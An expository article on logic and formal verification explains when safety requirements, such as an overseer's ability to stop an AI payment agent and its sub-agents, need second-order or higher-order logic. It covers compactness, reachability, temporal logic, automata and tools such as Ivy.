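# Which safety properties need higher-order logic to state formally

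## Orders of logic and what it means that a property cannot be expressed

Formal specification means writing what a system must or must not do as a formula of mathematical logic, so that people can determine by calculation or proof whether the system complies. Computer scientists have used it on concurrent programs since the 1970s, and it can also be used on an AI agent that spends money or gives instructions on someone's behalf. It works only if the chosen logic has a formula for the requirement, and the simpler logics have no formula for some safety requirements.

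The logics discussed here differ in their quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there exists". Propositional logic has no quantifiers and joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". First-order logic has quantifiers that range over individual objects. Second-order logic adds quantifiers over sets of those objects and relations between them, and higher-order logic adds sets of sets, functions on functions, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) traces second-order logic to Gottlob Frege's work of 1879. Second-order logic differs greatly from first-order logic in what it can express and in how hard its formulas are to check, although early logicians used the two side by side as if they differed little.

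### One requirement in three logics

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The payment agent can delegate work to sub-agents, which can delegate in turn. Some employees are overseers, and a permissions table lists which agents each overseer can stop. The company wants an overseer to be able to stop the payment agent and every agent that works for it, directly or through others.

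If there are exactly two sub-agents, propositional logic is enough. Let s₀ stand for "an overseer can stop the payment agent", and let s₁ and s₂ stand for the same claim about the two sub-agents. The requirement is

s₀ ∧ s₁ ∧ s₂

(∧ means "and"). When a third sub-agent appears, somebody has to write a new formula.

First-order logic removes that chore. It needs a vocabulary, meaning the basic predicates, functions and names that a formula may use. Here p names the payment agent, D(x, y) means that x delegates to y, and Stoppable(x) abbreviates "there exists an overseer who can stop x". Then

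Stoppable(p) ∧ ∀x (D(p, x) → Stoppable(x))

covers any number of direct sub-agents (∀ is "for all", → is "if … then"). It misses the sub-agents of sub-agents. A further clause can take care of two steps of delegation, and another of three, but each clause handles one length and a formula has only finitely many clauses.

The second-order version covers all lengths at once:

∃X [ X(p) ∧ ∀y∀z ((X(y) ∧ D(y, z)) → X(z)) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → Stoppable(y)) ]

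In words, the condition is that there exists a set X of agents such that the payment agent is in X, whoever receives work from a member of X is also in X, and an overseer can stop every member of X. Suppose the payment agent p delegates to a, a delegates to b, b delegates to c, and nobody can stop c. Any set that meets the first two requirements must contain the whole chain, including c, so it fails the third. If overseers can stop everyone in the chain, the chain itself serves as X.

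This formula quantifies over sets but not relations, so it belongs to monadic second-order logic (MSO). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same kind of quantifier, over sets closed under a graph's edges, to express that the graph is connected.

A third-order requirement about the same company might concern sign-off rules, each of which lists the groups of overseers who may jointly release a large payment. A group is a set of people, so a rule is a set of sets, and "there exists a sign-off rule under which no two people can release a payment on their own" quantifies over sets of sets. Requirements like this are less common than the phrase "higher-order" might suggest. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) needs only second-order logic for all its examples of security policies, and it leaves open whether policies of interest need full second-order logic.

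### Inexpressible in which vocabulary, over which structures?

A formula is true or false only in a structure, which is a domain of objects together with a meaning for each symbol of the vocabulary. The company's delegation chart on a given morning is a structure whose objects are agents and employees. A sentence expresses a property over a class of structures when it is true in exactly those structures in the class that have the property. A property is inexpressible in a logic over that class when every sentence of the logic is true in some structure in the class that lacks the property or false in some structure in the class that has it.

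Trying out formulas can never prove that no formula expresses a property. Logicians often use the Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game instead, which is played on two structures, only one of which has the property. In each round, the first player picks an object in either structure, and the second player picks one in the other. The second player wins if, after n rounds, the chosen objects stand in the same basic relations in both structures. If the vocabulary has finitely many relations and for every n there is such a pair on which the second player can always win, then no first-order formula expresses the property. In the second-order game, the players may also pick sets and relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, winning strategies for the second player are then very difficult to find unless the two structures are copies of each other.

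Whether first-order logic can express the property depends on the class of structures. If the company's software caps the number of agents at ten, a chain that never repeats an agent has at most nine steps, so nine first-order clauses, plus one for the payment agent itself, express the property. Without a cap, no first-order sentence over this vocabulary expresses it, even if every company has finitely many agents.

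It depends on the vocabulary too. Let the software keep one more state variable for each agent, a flag F. The software sets F on the payment agent and copies it to the recipient whenever a flagged agent delegates. Now the company can write

F(p) ∧ ∀y∀z ((F(y) ∧ D(y, z)) → F(z)) ∧ ∀y (F(y) → Stoppable(y))

which is first-order. It is the second-order formula with ∃X struck off and F put in place of X. The flag is a witness, a concrete set that makes the "there exists a set" claim true. The step also works in reverse: logicians speak of an existential second-order quantifier as "guessing" a relation that the vocabulary lacks.

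Someone has to build the flag and keep it accurate. If the software fails to copy it, the middle clause is false and the check exposes the fault. If the software leaves it on an agent that no longer works for the payment agent, this can cause a false alarm, and no first-order sentence in the enlarged vocabulary can require that F hold of *exactly* the agents down the chain. Flagging too many agents does little harm for this requirement, but the exact set may matter for others.

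A more drastic re-encoding changes what counts as an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that third-order logic over the natural numbers is just second-order logic over a structure that contains the numbers and all sets of numbers. That, in turn, is first-order logic over a structure that also contains all sets of such sets. One can likewise treat sets of agents as objects, with "is a member of" as an ordinary relation. However, first-order axioms alone cannot guarantee that the structure contains every set.

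### Traces, and two meanings of "safety"

A delegation chart is a snapshot. Many requirements concern what happens over time, and for those the usual structure is a trace: the record of one run of a system, as a sequence of states. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, take every trace to be infinite and represent a run that ends by repeating its last state for ever. A trace property is a set of traces, namely those that meet some condition, and a system has the property when all its traces belong to the set. "The agent makes no payment after a stop command" is one:

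¬∃i∃j (i < j ∧ StopCommand(i) ∧ Pay(j))

Here ¬ means "not", and the objects are moments, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Clarkson and Schneider give a formula of the same form for a policy that forbids a program from writing to the network after it reads a file.

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties one must prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. His running example was a buffer between two processes, where the safety property is that the producer never adds a message to a full buffer and the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer. He later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

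Neither description is exact enough to prove theorems about. In the formal definition that Alpern and Schneider use, a set of traces P is a safety property if and only if, for every trace σ outside P,

there exists i such that, for every infinite continuation β, σᵢβ is outside P,

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. Every violation, that is, shows after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that lands in P, so that no finite stretch of behaviour is ever beyond repair. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "The agent keeps logging until it shuts down, and it does shut down" splits into a ban on gaps in the log before shutdown, which is safety, and the promise of a shutdown, which is liveness.

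In ordinary use, a safety requirement is anything people want of a system for safety's sake, which differs from this technical sense. "After a stop command, the agent eventually shuts down" is a safety requirement in the ordinary sense, but technically it is a liveness property, because however long the agent has stalled, it might still shut down at the next step. Adding a deadline of ten steps makes it a safety property. Conversely, Alpern and Schneider list first-come-first-served among their safety properties, so "the agent pays invoices in the order they arrive" qualifies even though violating it endangers no one. Some safety requirements are not trace properties at all. Checking whether the agent's payments leak a secret requires comparing several runs, so the requirement that they not leak it is a hyperproperty, a condition on the whole set of a system's traces.

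The definition of a safety property also doesn't determine the order of logic needed to state one, because P can be any set of traces that meets the definition. A set containing a single trace meets it, since every other trace differs from that one at some definite moment. Each trace therefore gives its own safety property. There are uncountably many traces but only countably many formulas, so most safety properties have no formula at any order.

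*A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) identifies a fragment of first-order logic that captures exactly the safety properties expressible in linear temporal logic (LTL), which is propositional logic with operators such as "next" and "until". In this fragment, "for all" can range over every later moment, but "there exists" can range only over the moments between two already mentioned. The restriction makes sense because an unbounded "there exists" could require something to happen eventually, and no finite record can show that it never will.

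### Three things to decide about a formula

Once the company has a formula, it may want to know whether its present system satisfies it, which is a model checking problem. If it worries that its requirements contradict one another, it needs to check satisfiability, which means finding out whether the formula is true in at least one structure. If it wants to know whether its written policy guarantees the requirement however the agents are arranged, it needs to check whether the formula "if the policy holds, then the requirement holds" is valid, meaning true in every structure. Each of these last two problems reduces to the other, because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

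A problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct answer. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts with "yes" whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an algorithm that decides the validity of first-order sentences. Vardi's *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* recounts that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that there is none. First-order validity is still semi-decidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* describes a procedure that lists all strings of symbols in order of length and picks out those that are proofs. Every valid sentence eventually appears as the last line of one of these proofs. Second-order validity is not even semi-decidable, because no mechanical proof system yields all the valid second-order sentences.

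Order alone does not determine difficulty. First-order arithmetic with addition and multiplication is undecidable, but Richard Büchi proved in 1962 that the monadic second-order theory of the same numbers with only "plus one" is decidable. Difficulty depends as much on the task as on the logic. For HyperLTL, which extends LTL with quantifiers over traces, model checking of finite systems is decidable but satisfiability is not even semi-decidable, as Frenkel, Regaud and Zimmermann (2023) explain in *The Complexity of Second-order HyperLTL*.

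Model checking can be easy, as the payment agent example shows. On a chart with 40 agents, the second-order formula ranges over 2⁴⁰ sets, about a trillion. That number is finite, so the check is decidable in principle. In practice, a program can start at the payment agent, follow the delegations, and check whether an overseer can stop each agent it meets, which takes at most 40 checks.

### "First-order" over which objects?

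Researchers differ in what they treat as the objects when they count orders, which causes confusion in the literature on traces. If the objects are moments, a trace that records only whether the agent is paying amounts to a set of moments, such as {3, 7, 12} if the agent pays only at those three. A trace that records five such facts amounts to five sets. The phrase "for every possible trace" then quantifies over sets, which makes it second-order. If the objects are traces, the same phrase is first-order.

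*Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) turns this observation into a theorem. Its logic is defined as first-order, with traces and moments as two sorts of object. The paper proves that when the trace quantifiers range over all possible traces, this logic has the same expressive power as monadic second-order logic over the moments. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2023) treats traces as its basic objects, so a quantifier over traces is first-order and a quantifier over sets of traces is second-order. *The First-Order Logic of Hyperproperties* (2016) instead uses positions on traces as its objects, with a relation that links positions at the same time on different traces.

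| What the quantifier ranges over | If traces and moments are both objects | If only moments are objects |
|---|---|---|
| moments | first-order | first-order |
| traces | first-order | second-order |
| sets of traces | second-order | third-order |

The right-hand column is the better indicator of difficulty. Frenkel and colleagues proved that model checking with unrestricted quantifiers over sets of traces is exactly as hard as deciding truth in third-order arithmetic, where quantifiers can also range over sets of sets of numbers.

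Most requirements about the payment agent quantify over the traces *of a given system*, and the equivalence that Chalupa and colleagues proved does not extend to such quantifiers. Each one ranges over a particular collection of sets of moments, and in general no monadic second-order formula over the moments defines that collection. The system's set of traces has to be added as an extra predicate, so the order of the formula again depends on what the vocabulary already contains.

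## Chains of any length: reachability, finiteness and termination

Suppose a company works with an agent u that is run by an outside contractor and that the company doesn't trust. The company wants no chain of delegations to lead from u to the account m, which holds the company's money. Let D(x, m) mean that x can draw on m. If u delegates to b and b can draw on m, such a chain exists, even though u itself can't draw on m.

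Reachability is the question of whether a chain of links leads from one object to another. Libkin (2012), in *Elements of Finite Model Theory*, introduces it with a company database that records each employee's immediate manager. A first-order query can find an employee's manager's manager, but no first-order query can find everyone above that employee in the hierarchy.

### The compactness proof

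The usual proof that first-order logic cannot define reachability uses the compactness theorem. By this theorem, if every finite subset of a set of first-order sentences is true in some structure, then some structure makes the whole set true, even if the set is infinite. If no structure did, one could prove a contradiction from the set. That proof would use only finitely many of the sentences, so no structure could make those sentences all true.

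Now suppose that some first-order sentence Φ is true exactly when a chain leads from u to m. (A sentence for the company's requirement would give us Φ, by negation.) For each n, let Ψₙ state that no chain of exactly n links leads from u to m. Each Ψₙ is first-order. Ψ₃, for example, is

¬∃x∃y (D(u, x) ∧ D(x, y) ∧ D(y, m))

1. Put Φ and all of Ψ₁, Ψ₂, Ψ₃ and so on into one set.
2. Take any finite selection from it, and let N be the largest n for which the selection contains Ψₙ. A company whose only delegations form a single chain of N + 1 links from u to m makes the whole selection true.
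3. By compactness, some structure makes the entire set true.
4. Since Φ is true there, a chain leads from u to m, and it has some number n of links. But Ψₙ is true as well, so no such chain exists.

The contradiction shows that no such Φ exists. Libkin gives essentially this proof for the related property of graph connectivity. One can picture the problem as two endless chains that never meet, one leading away from u and the other leading into m. Every first-order sentence has the same truth value in this broken chain as in some sufficiently long unbroken one.

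### Why finite companies need another proof

Real companies have finitely many agents, and compactness fails when only finite structures count. Libkin's counterexample is the set of sentences "there are at least n objects", one for each n. Any finite selection is true in some finite structure, but no finite structure makes them all true. The compactness proof therefore leaves open whether some first-order sentence gives the right answer on every finite chart. Ronald Fagin proved in 1974 that none does, and Alfred Aho and Jeffrey Ullman rediscovered the result in 1979.

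Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé games can prove that first-order logic cannot express reachability, but a locality argument is easier. Suppose a first-order formula φ(x, y) nests its quantifiers at most k deep. Libkin proves that its truth then depends only on the surroundings of x and y up to a distance of (3ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/2 links, counted in either direction. For k = 3, the distance is 40.

Suppose each agent in a line of 250 delegates to the next, and φ(x, y) is meant to state that a chain leads from x to y. Agents 84 and 167 are each in the middle of an unbroken stretch of 81 agents, which extends 40 links in both directions, and the two stretches do not touch. Swapping the two agents changes nothing within that distance, so φ(84, 167) and φ(167, 84) have the same truth value. But a chain leads from 84 to 167 and none leads back, so φ does not express what it was meant to. A formula with more deeply nested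 quantifiers fails in the same way on a longer line.

First-order logic can still describe long chains if their length has a limit. A formula for a chain of at most two links uses one middle agent. A formula for at most four links uses a middle agent with a chain of at most two links on each side, and each doubling adds one level of quantifier nesting. Ten levels cover chains of up to 1,024 links, but the formula, written out, contains 1,023 quantifiers.

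### Second-order logic and the logics in between

The second-order formula has the same form as the earlier one about stopping agents:

∃X [ X(u) ∧ ∀y∀z ((X(y) ∧ D(y, z)) → X(z)) ∧ ¬X(m) ]

The formula states that some set contains the untrusted agent u, is closed under delegation and excludes the account m. If no chain leads from u to m, the set of everything u can reach meets these conditions. If a chain leads there, no such set exists, because any set that contains u and is closed under delegation must contain the whole chain, including m.

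This requirement does not need the full power of quantifying over all sets. Transitive closure logic, which Neil Immerman introduced, is one of several logics between first-order and second-order. It adds to first-order logic a single operator for "a chain of such links leads from … to …". With this operator, the requirement can be written as ¬[TC D](u, m). Common knowledge can also be defined by reachability, with a link between two runs whenever some agent cannot tell them apart.

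Least fixpoint logic is more general and adds an operator for repeating a rule until nothing changes. Here the rule puts y in the set if y is u, or if a member of the set delegates to y. Starting from the empty set, the first round adds u, the next adds everyone to whom u delegates, and on a finite chart some round eventually adds nobody. The result is a fixpoint, a set that the rule leaves unchanged, and it is the smallest one. The requirement becomes

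¬[lfp X, y : y = u ∨ ∃x (X(x) ∧ D(x, y))](m)

The rule may not use X under an odd number of negations, so a larger set never leads to fewer additions, and a least fixpoint therefore exists. Datalog, a rule language for databases, expresses the same thing as a short program: u is reachable, and z is reachable if some reachable y delegates to z. Beckert and Trentelman, in *Second-Order Principles in Specification Languages for Object-Oriented Programs*, found such devices in several practical languages, including a closure operator in Alloy and recursion in the Java Modeling Language. They complained that designers often added them ad hoc, unaware of the underlying logic.

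The word "least" adds expressive power that plain first-order logic lacks. First-order logic can express the condition that an agent has a flag if and only if it is u or receives work from a flagged agent. But suppose two agents delegate to each other and nobody else delegates to either. Each can then have a flag because the other does, although u reaches neither. This cannot happen on a finite chart without cycles, because tracing a flag back from delegator to delegator must end at u. Beckert and Trentelman note that transitive closure is expressible in a first-order setting when the structure is finite and acyclic. This does not contradict the locality proof, because the flag is an addition to the vocabulary.

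Formulas in the logics in between are also easier to check. Fagin proved that, over finite structures, formulas that begin with "there exists a set or relation" and are otherwise first-order express exactly the properties in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Immerman and Moshe Vardi showed in 1982 that least fixpoint logic expresses exactly the properties that a program can decide in polynomial time, provided the structure includes an ordering of its objects. The fixpoint version is therefore quick to evaluate on any given chart. Proving something about charts of every size is harder, because these logics also lack compactness.

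### Witnesses and inductive invariants

The company would like to know that its software never produces a bad chart, however many agents it creates. This is reachability again, with states of the whole system in place of agents and single steps of the software in place of delegations. No unsafe state is reachable if some set of states meets three conditions:

- initiation: every initial state is in the set;
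- safety: no unsafe state is in the set;
- consecution: from a state in the set, every step leads to a state in the set.

A formula that defines such a set is an inductive invariant, and it is the witness for the second-order claim. Once a person or a tool supplies it as a first-order formula, only three first-order implications remain to be checked.

Suppose the flag that the software copies at each delegation now starts from u, and the software never gives a flagged agent access to the account. The proposed invariant is that the flagged set contains u, is closed under delegation and excludes m. Consecution fails when u delegates to an agent b that can already draw on the account. The software flags b but not the account, even though b can draw on it. The failed check exposes a real fault, because the chain from u to m is now complete.

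One repair is to store a relation R(x, w), "a chain leads from x to w", in which every object reaches itself. When y delegates to z, the software adds the pair (x, w) wherever R(x, y) and R(z, w) already hold. It blocks the delegation if R(u, y) and R(z, m) hold. The new invariant is that R is reflexive and transitive, R contains D, and R(u, m) is false. At the start, with no delegations, everything reaches only itself. After that, a step could make R(u, m) true only if R(u, y) and R(z, m) already held, and the software blocks exactly those steps. If someone revokes a delegation, the software can leave R unchanged, which is safe but may block some harmless delegations later.

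### Ivy and the EPR fragment

An automatic prover can still fail to settle a first-order implication, because first-order validity is undecidable. *Ivy* (Padon, McMillan and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool that avoids this problem by limiting what users can write. The checks the tool generates belong to the effectively propositional fragment (EPR), in which every "there exists" quantifier comes before every "for all" quantifier and there are no function symbols. (Ivy relaxes the ban on functions slightly.) An algorithm can always determine whether an EPR sentence is satisfiable.

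The reason is that such a sentence, if true in any structure, is true in a small one. If we keep from such a structure only the objects that the "there exists" quantifiers and the constants pick out, whatever was true of all objects is still true of those that remain. For example, if a step can break the transitivity of R, there is a counterexample containing only u, m, the two agents in the new delegation and three objects that violate transitivity. That is at most seven objects, so a finite search settles the matter for companies of every size.

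Users have to find the invariant with Ivy's help. When the conditions fail, Ivy displays a small counterexample as a graph. The user decides which of its features matter, and Ivy proposes a general formula that excludes all states with those features. Padon and colleagues' main example is a protocol in which computers arranged in a ring elect a leader by passing identity numbers around. "There is at most one leader" is true of every reachable state, but it is not inductive on its own. Three rounds with Ivy added three clauses, including one stating that a leader's number is higher than everyone else's. Together, the four clauses form an inductive invariant for rings of any size.

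Ivy's creators proved six protocols safe in this way, with 3 to 12 rounds of guidance for each. They verified a lock server in less than an hour, where an earlier team had written a proof of about 500 lines in the proof assistant Coq. A distributed lock took them a few hours, compared with a few days for another team using the verifier Dafny. Because they built Ivy themselves and the models differed somewhat, these times are better evidence of what an expert can achieve with it than of what a newcomer should expect.

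Two of the six protocols depend on reachability. One is for network switches that learn where to forward packets. Padon and colleagues stored the closure of its forwarding relation and updated it at every change, much as with R above. The other, Chord, keeps a changing set of computers connected in a ring. An earlier proof for Chord used the transitive closure operator and covered at most eight participants. Padon and colleagues found an invariant that doesn't use the operator and works for any number of participants.

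In a database protocol, the restriction ruled out requiring that every part of a transaction read or write at least one row, because "for every part there exists a row" puts the quantifiers in the wrong order. The model had to allow empty parts instead. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) object that EPR excludes common ways of modelling protocols, and their method drops it.

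In their method, a conventional algorithm finds a state from which the system could go wrong, a language model suggests invariant clauses that exclude it, and a checker discards the bad suggestions. This produced invariants for all 29 protocols they tried, and they then proved each invariant inductive for unbounded instances. When they instead asked a model for the whole invariant of the two-phase commit protocol, it failed 44 times because it kept including clauses that were too strong. With the task divided, two calls to the model and 171 seconds were enough.

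Sometimes the company also wants a tool to choose the rule, for instance which delegations to permit. *How to Win First-Order Safety Games* (Seidl, Müller and Finkbeiner, 2019) treats such problems as games between the designer and the environment. Even if someone supplies the invariant, checking it means asking whether a suitable rule exists. A rule is a relation, so the check again needs a second-order quantifier. The paper shows how to eliminate this quantifier for a useful class of invariants, but not for all.

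### Finiteness and Arrow's theorem

First-order logic cannot state that a structure is finite. If some sentence did, one could add to it the sentences "there are at least n objects" for every n. Any finite number of these sentences would be true together in a large enough finite structure, so by compactness all of them would be true in some structure, which would have to be both finite and infinite. Second-order logic can state finiteness by saying that every one-to-one function from the domain to itself is onto.

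No extra relation can serve as a witness, checkable in first-order logic, that a structure is finite, because the same compactness argument applies in the enlarged vocabulary. For the same reason, the claim that a chain from u to m *exists* has no such witness, although the claim that no chain exists has one.

Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, shows that the difference can matter. Suppose the company's overseers each rank three responses to an incident (continue, pause and stop), and a rule turns their rankings into a joint ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three options, no rule satisfies all of the following:

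- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the joint ranking;
- the joint order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two;
- no single voter's ranking always becomes the joint ranking.

The theorem concerns every possible combination of rankings. *First-Order Logic Formalisation of Impossibility Theorems in Preference Aggregation* (Grandi and Endriss, 2013) avoids the second-order logic this seems to need by treating each combination as an object. An axiom ensures that swapping two options in one voter's ranking always gives another such object. With finitely many options, repeated swaps produce every combination.

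Finiteness is still a problem, because Arrow's theorem is equivalent to the statement that these axioms have no *finite* model, and they do have infinite ones. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that a rule for infinitely many voters can satisfy all three conditions. The axioms are therefore consistent, so no first-order proof can derive a contradiction from them. The difference lies in the winning groups, which are groups of voters whose unanimous preference always prevails. With finitely many voters, one can always narrow these groups down to a single person, who is then a dictator, but with infinitely many the narrowing may never reach one person.

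Grandi and Endriss show that a first-order proof exists for each n if one adds an axiom that there are exactly n voters. A company with seven overseers needs only the proof for n = 7. To cover every finite number in one theorem, Tobias Nipkow and Freek Wiedijk used proof checkers whose languages can express finiteness.

Verification tools run into the same difficulty. Lotan, Frenkel and Shoham (2024), in *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic*, give an example that carries over to the payment agent. Suppose that delegations form a tree, and each agent shuts down only after all its direct sub-agents have reported that they have shut down. In every finite tree, if the payment agent has shut down, so has every agent below it. But the first-order axioms for "is below" also allow an infinite structure in which the payment agent has infinitely many agents below it and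 no direct sub-agent, just as no fraction comes directly after zero. With no direct sub-agent to wait for, it can shut down at once while all the others keep running.

An automatic prover may report this as a violation, although no real company could look like that. EPR rules out such false alarms because whenever a counterexample exists, a finite one does too, but "all direct sub-agents have reported" falls outside EPR. Lotan and colleagues instead use induction on size. The user describes how to remove one agent from any instance above a certain size so that a violation in the larger instance would also appear in the smaller one. A solver checks that this holds, and then only the small instances need direct verification. The method can work even when no first-order inductive invariant exists.

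### Termination

The company may also want delegation to come to an end, so that no task passes from agent to agent for ever. Compactness again shows that no first-order sentence can express this. Suppose one did, and add names c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, with a sentence for each n that cₙ delegates to cₙ₊₁. A finite chain satisfies any finite selection, but the whole set describes an endless chain. In second-order logic the requirement is

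∀X [ ∃x X(x) → ∃x (X(x) ∧ ∀y (D(x, y) → ¬X(y))) ]

In words, every non-empty set of agents has a member that delegates to nobody in the set. This rules out endless chains and cycles, because the agents in either would form a set without such a member.

Reachability can be stated as termination in dynamic logic, whose formulas can contain programs. Beckert and Trentelman express "y is reachable from x" as the claim that a loop terminates when it starts at x and keeps moving to the next object until it reaches y.

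In practice people prove termination by assigning a number to each agent and showing that it falls with every delegation. If the payment agent starts with 5 and the numbers cannot go below 0, no chain from it has more than five links, and first-order logic is enough. If the starting number has no fixed limit, the proof relies on there being no endless countdown through the natural numbers. No set of first-order axioms guarantees this, because by compactness any first-order axioms true of the natural numbers also have models with extra numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones, from which one can count down without end. The check that the number falls at each step is still first-order, but the conclusion that delegation stops has to come from outside first-order logic.

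## Requirements on a single run: temporal logic and its limits

Requirements on one run of the payment agent compare moments: one event must come before another, or must follow it sooner or later. The usual notation for them is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. Its formulas start from facts about the current state, such as *stop* (an overseer gives a stop command), *pay* or *off*. They combine these with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and with four temporal operators:

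- X φ ("next"): φ is true at the next moment;
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every moment before that;
- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later moment;
- G φ ("always"): φ is true now and at every later moment.

A trace satisfies a formula that is true at its moment 0. Two requirements on the payment agent are

G(stop → X G ¬pay)

G(stop → F off)

The upper formula forbids any payment after a stop command, and the lower one requires the agent to shut down eventually after each such command. Many versions of LTL also have operators about the past, such as O φ ("once"), which means that φ is true now or was true earlier. With this operator, "the agent pays only after an approval" becomes G(pay → O approve). Cimatti and colleagues point out that every safety property expressible in LTL can be written as G followed by a formula that refers only to the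 present and the past. The stop rule, for example, becomes "whenever the agent pays, no stop command has come before". A monitor then only has to re-evaluate the formula inside G at each step.

### Kamp's theorem

LTL has no variables, but its operators conceal quantifiers over moments. The shutdown requirement is the first-order formula

∀i (Stop(i) → ∃j (i ≤ j ∧ Off(j)))

and every other LTL formula translates in the same way. In his doctoral thesis of 1968, Hans Kamp proved the converse. Take a first-order formula about a moment whose vocabulary contains only the order of moments and one predicate for each fact about the state. Some formula built with "until" and its mirror image "since" is equivalent to it. According to Rabinovich (2014), in *A Proof of Kamp's theorem*, this holds for any order of time without gaps, such as the natural numbers or the real line, but the theorem does not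 cover the rational numbers. For traces that start at moment 0, the four operators above are enough.

So LTL looks propositional but expresses exactly what first-order logic can express about ordered moments. Rabinovich notes, however, that the LTL equivalents of some first-order formulas are necessarily so much longer that no tower of exponentials of fixed height (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) bounds the growth.

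### Every even step

Suppose the company requires its software to check the agent's log at every even step, starting at step 0, and allows extra checks at odd steps. This is a safety property, since any violation can be detected at the first even step without a check. Wolper (1983) proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* that no LTL formula expresses it. By Kamp's theorem, no first-order formula over ordered moments does either.

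One might try

check ∧ G(check → X X check)

but then a single extra check at step 3 would require further checks at steps 5, 7, 9 and so on for ever. Wolper discusses another near miss, in which checks and non-checks must alternate. That formula forbids extra checks altogether.

The proof uses traces in which the software checks the log at every step except step i. Wolper shows by induction on the structure of the formula that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such traces with i greater than n. Each "next" moves the evaluation one step closer to the gap, but it also uses up one of the n operators. "Always" and "until" can depend on steps arbitrarily far ahead, but each subformula has the same truth value at every step far enough before the gap, so adding one more such step changes nothing. A formula with five "next" operators therefore has the same truth value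 whether the missed check is at step 6, which breaks the rule, or at step 7, which doesn't.

Monadic second-order logic (MSO) can express the rule by quantifying over a set that alternates:

∃Q [ Q(0) ∧ ∀i (Q(i) ↔ ¬Q(i + 1)) ∧ ∀i (Q(i) → Check(i)) ]

The set Q contains 0 and every second number after it, so Q is the set of even numbers. The last clause requires a check at each of them.

Alternatively, the software can store a clock bit c that is true at step 0 and flips at every step. Then LTL is enough:

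c ∧ G(c ↔ X ¬c) ∧ G(c → check)

The bit c is a witness for Q, much like the flag that marked agents down a delegation chain. It is a better witness in that the first two clauses allow only one value for c at each step, so the formula is false if c is ever wrong. No first-order sentence could require the flag to mark exactly the right agents.

Finite automata can express more properties than LTL only because they can do this kind of counting. An automaton counts in this sense if repeating some sequence of events takes it through two or more states and back to where it started. Here, a step with a check moves the automaton from "even" to "odd", and another moves it back. LTL expresses exactly the properties that some automaton can check without such a cycle. For finite traces, *On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic* (Cohen, Perrin and Pin, 1993) gives an algorithm that determines whether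 a property given by an automaton has a temporal formula.

### Büchi's theorem and the price of second-order logic

Büchi proved that MSO over the natural numbers is decidable by showing that MSO formulas over moments express exactly the properties that finite automata can check. Because traces are infinite, an automaton accepts a trace if some way of reading it passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

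The translation builds an automaton for a formula piece by piece, starting from small automata for the simplest formulas. The automaton for "and" runs two automata side by side, and the automaton for "not" accepts exactly the traces the old one rejects. For "there exists a set X", the new automaton guesses at each step whether the current moment belongs to X. The finished formula is satisfiable if its automaton can reach an accepting state and return to it. Checking this requires searching only finitely many states, so this second-order logic is decidable, unlike first-order logic over delegation charts.

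In the translation, each "not" can make the automaton exponentially larger, and these increases compound when a formula alternates between "there exists a set" and "for all sets". Logicians call growth nonelementary when no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it.

Wolper avoided this increase in complexity by adding operators to LTL instead of quantifiers, each defined by a simple grammar. For the even-step rule, the grammar generates the endless word *ababab…*, where *a* stands for "check" and *b* for "anything". The extended logic can express any property that such a grammar defines. Its satisfiability problem is still PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows polynomially with the length of the formula.

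| Logic over moments | Expresses the even-step rule? | Cost of satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | no | PSPACE-complete |
| First-order logic with order | no | nonelementary |
| LTL with grammar operators | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| MSO, or LTL with quantifiers over sets | yes | nonelementary |

In the table, first-order logic requires as much computation as MSO, although it expresses less. Both require so much because they can state a complicated condition in a short formula.

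### Releases never exceed approvals

Now suppose that overseers approve payments and the agent releases them, with at most one such event per moment. The company requires that the number of releases so far never exceed the number of approvals so far. This too is a safety property, but no finite automaton can check it.

Suppose a finite automaton with k states accepted exactly the traces in which releases never outnumber approvals. It would accept a trace with k approvals in a row, then k releases, then nothing more. Reading the approvals takes it through a sequence of k + 1 states, counting the one it starts in, so some state appears twice. If we remove the approvals between those two appearances, the automaton can read the rest as before and still accept, although the trace now has more releases than approvals.

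By Büchi's theorem, no MSO formula over moments expresses the rule either. (Reward machines, the finite automata that set the reward for some learning agents, have the same limit.) Full second-order logic can express it by quantifying over a relation M that matches releases with approvals:

∃M [ ∀j (Release(j) → ∃i (i < j ∧ Approve(i) ∧ M(j, i))) ∧ ∀i∀j∀k ((M(j, i) ∧ M(k, i)) → j = k) ]

Every release has an earlier approval, and no two releases share one. If the rule holds, one can match the first release with the first approval, the second with the second, and so on. If it fails at some moment, there have been fewer approvals than releases by then.

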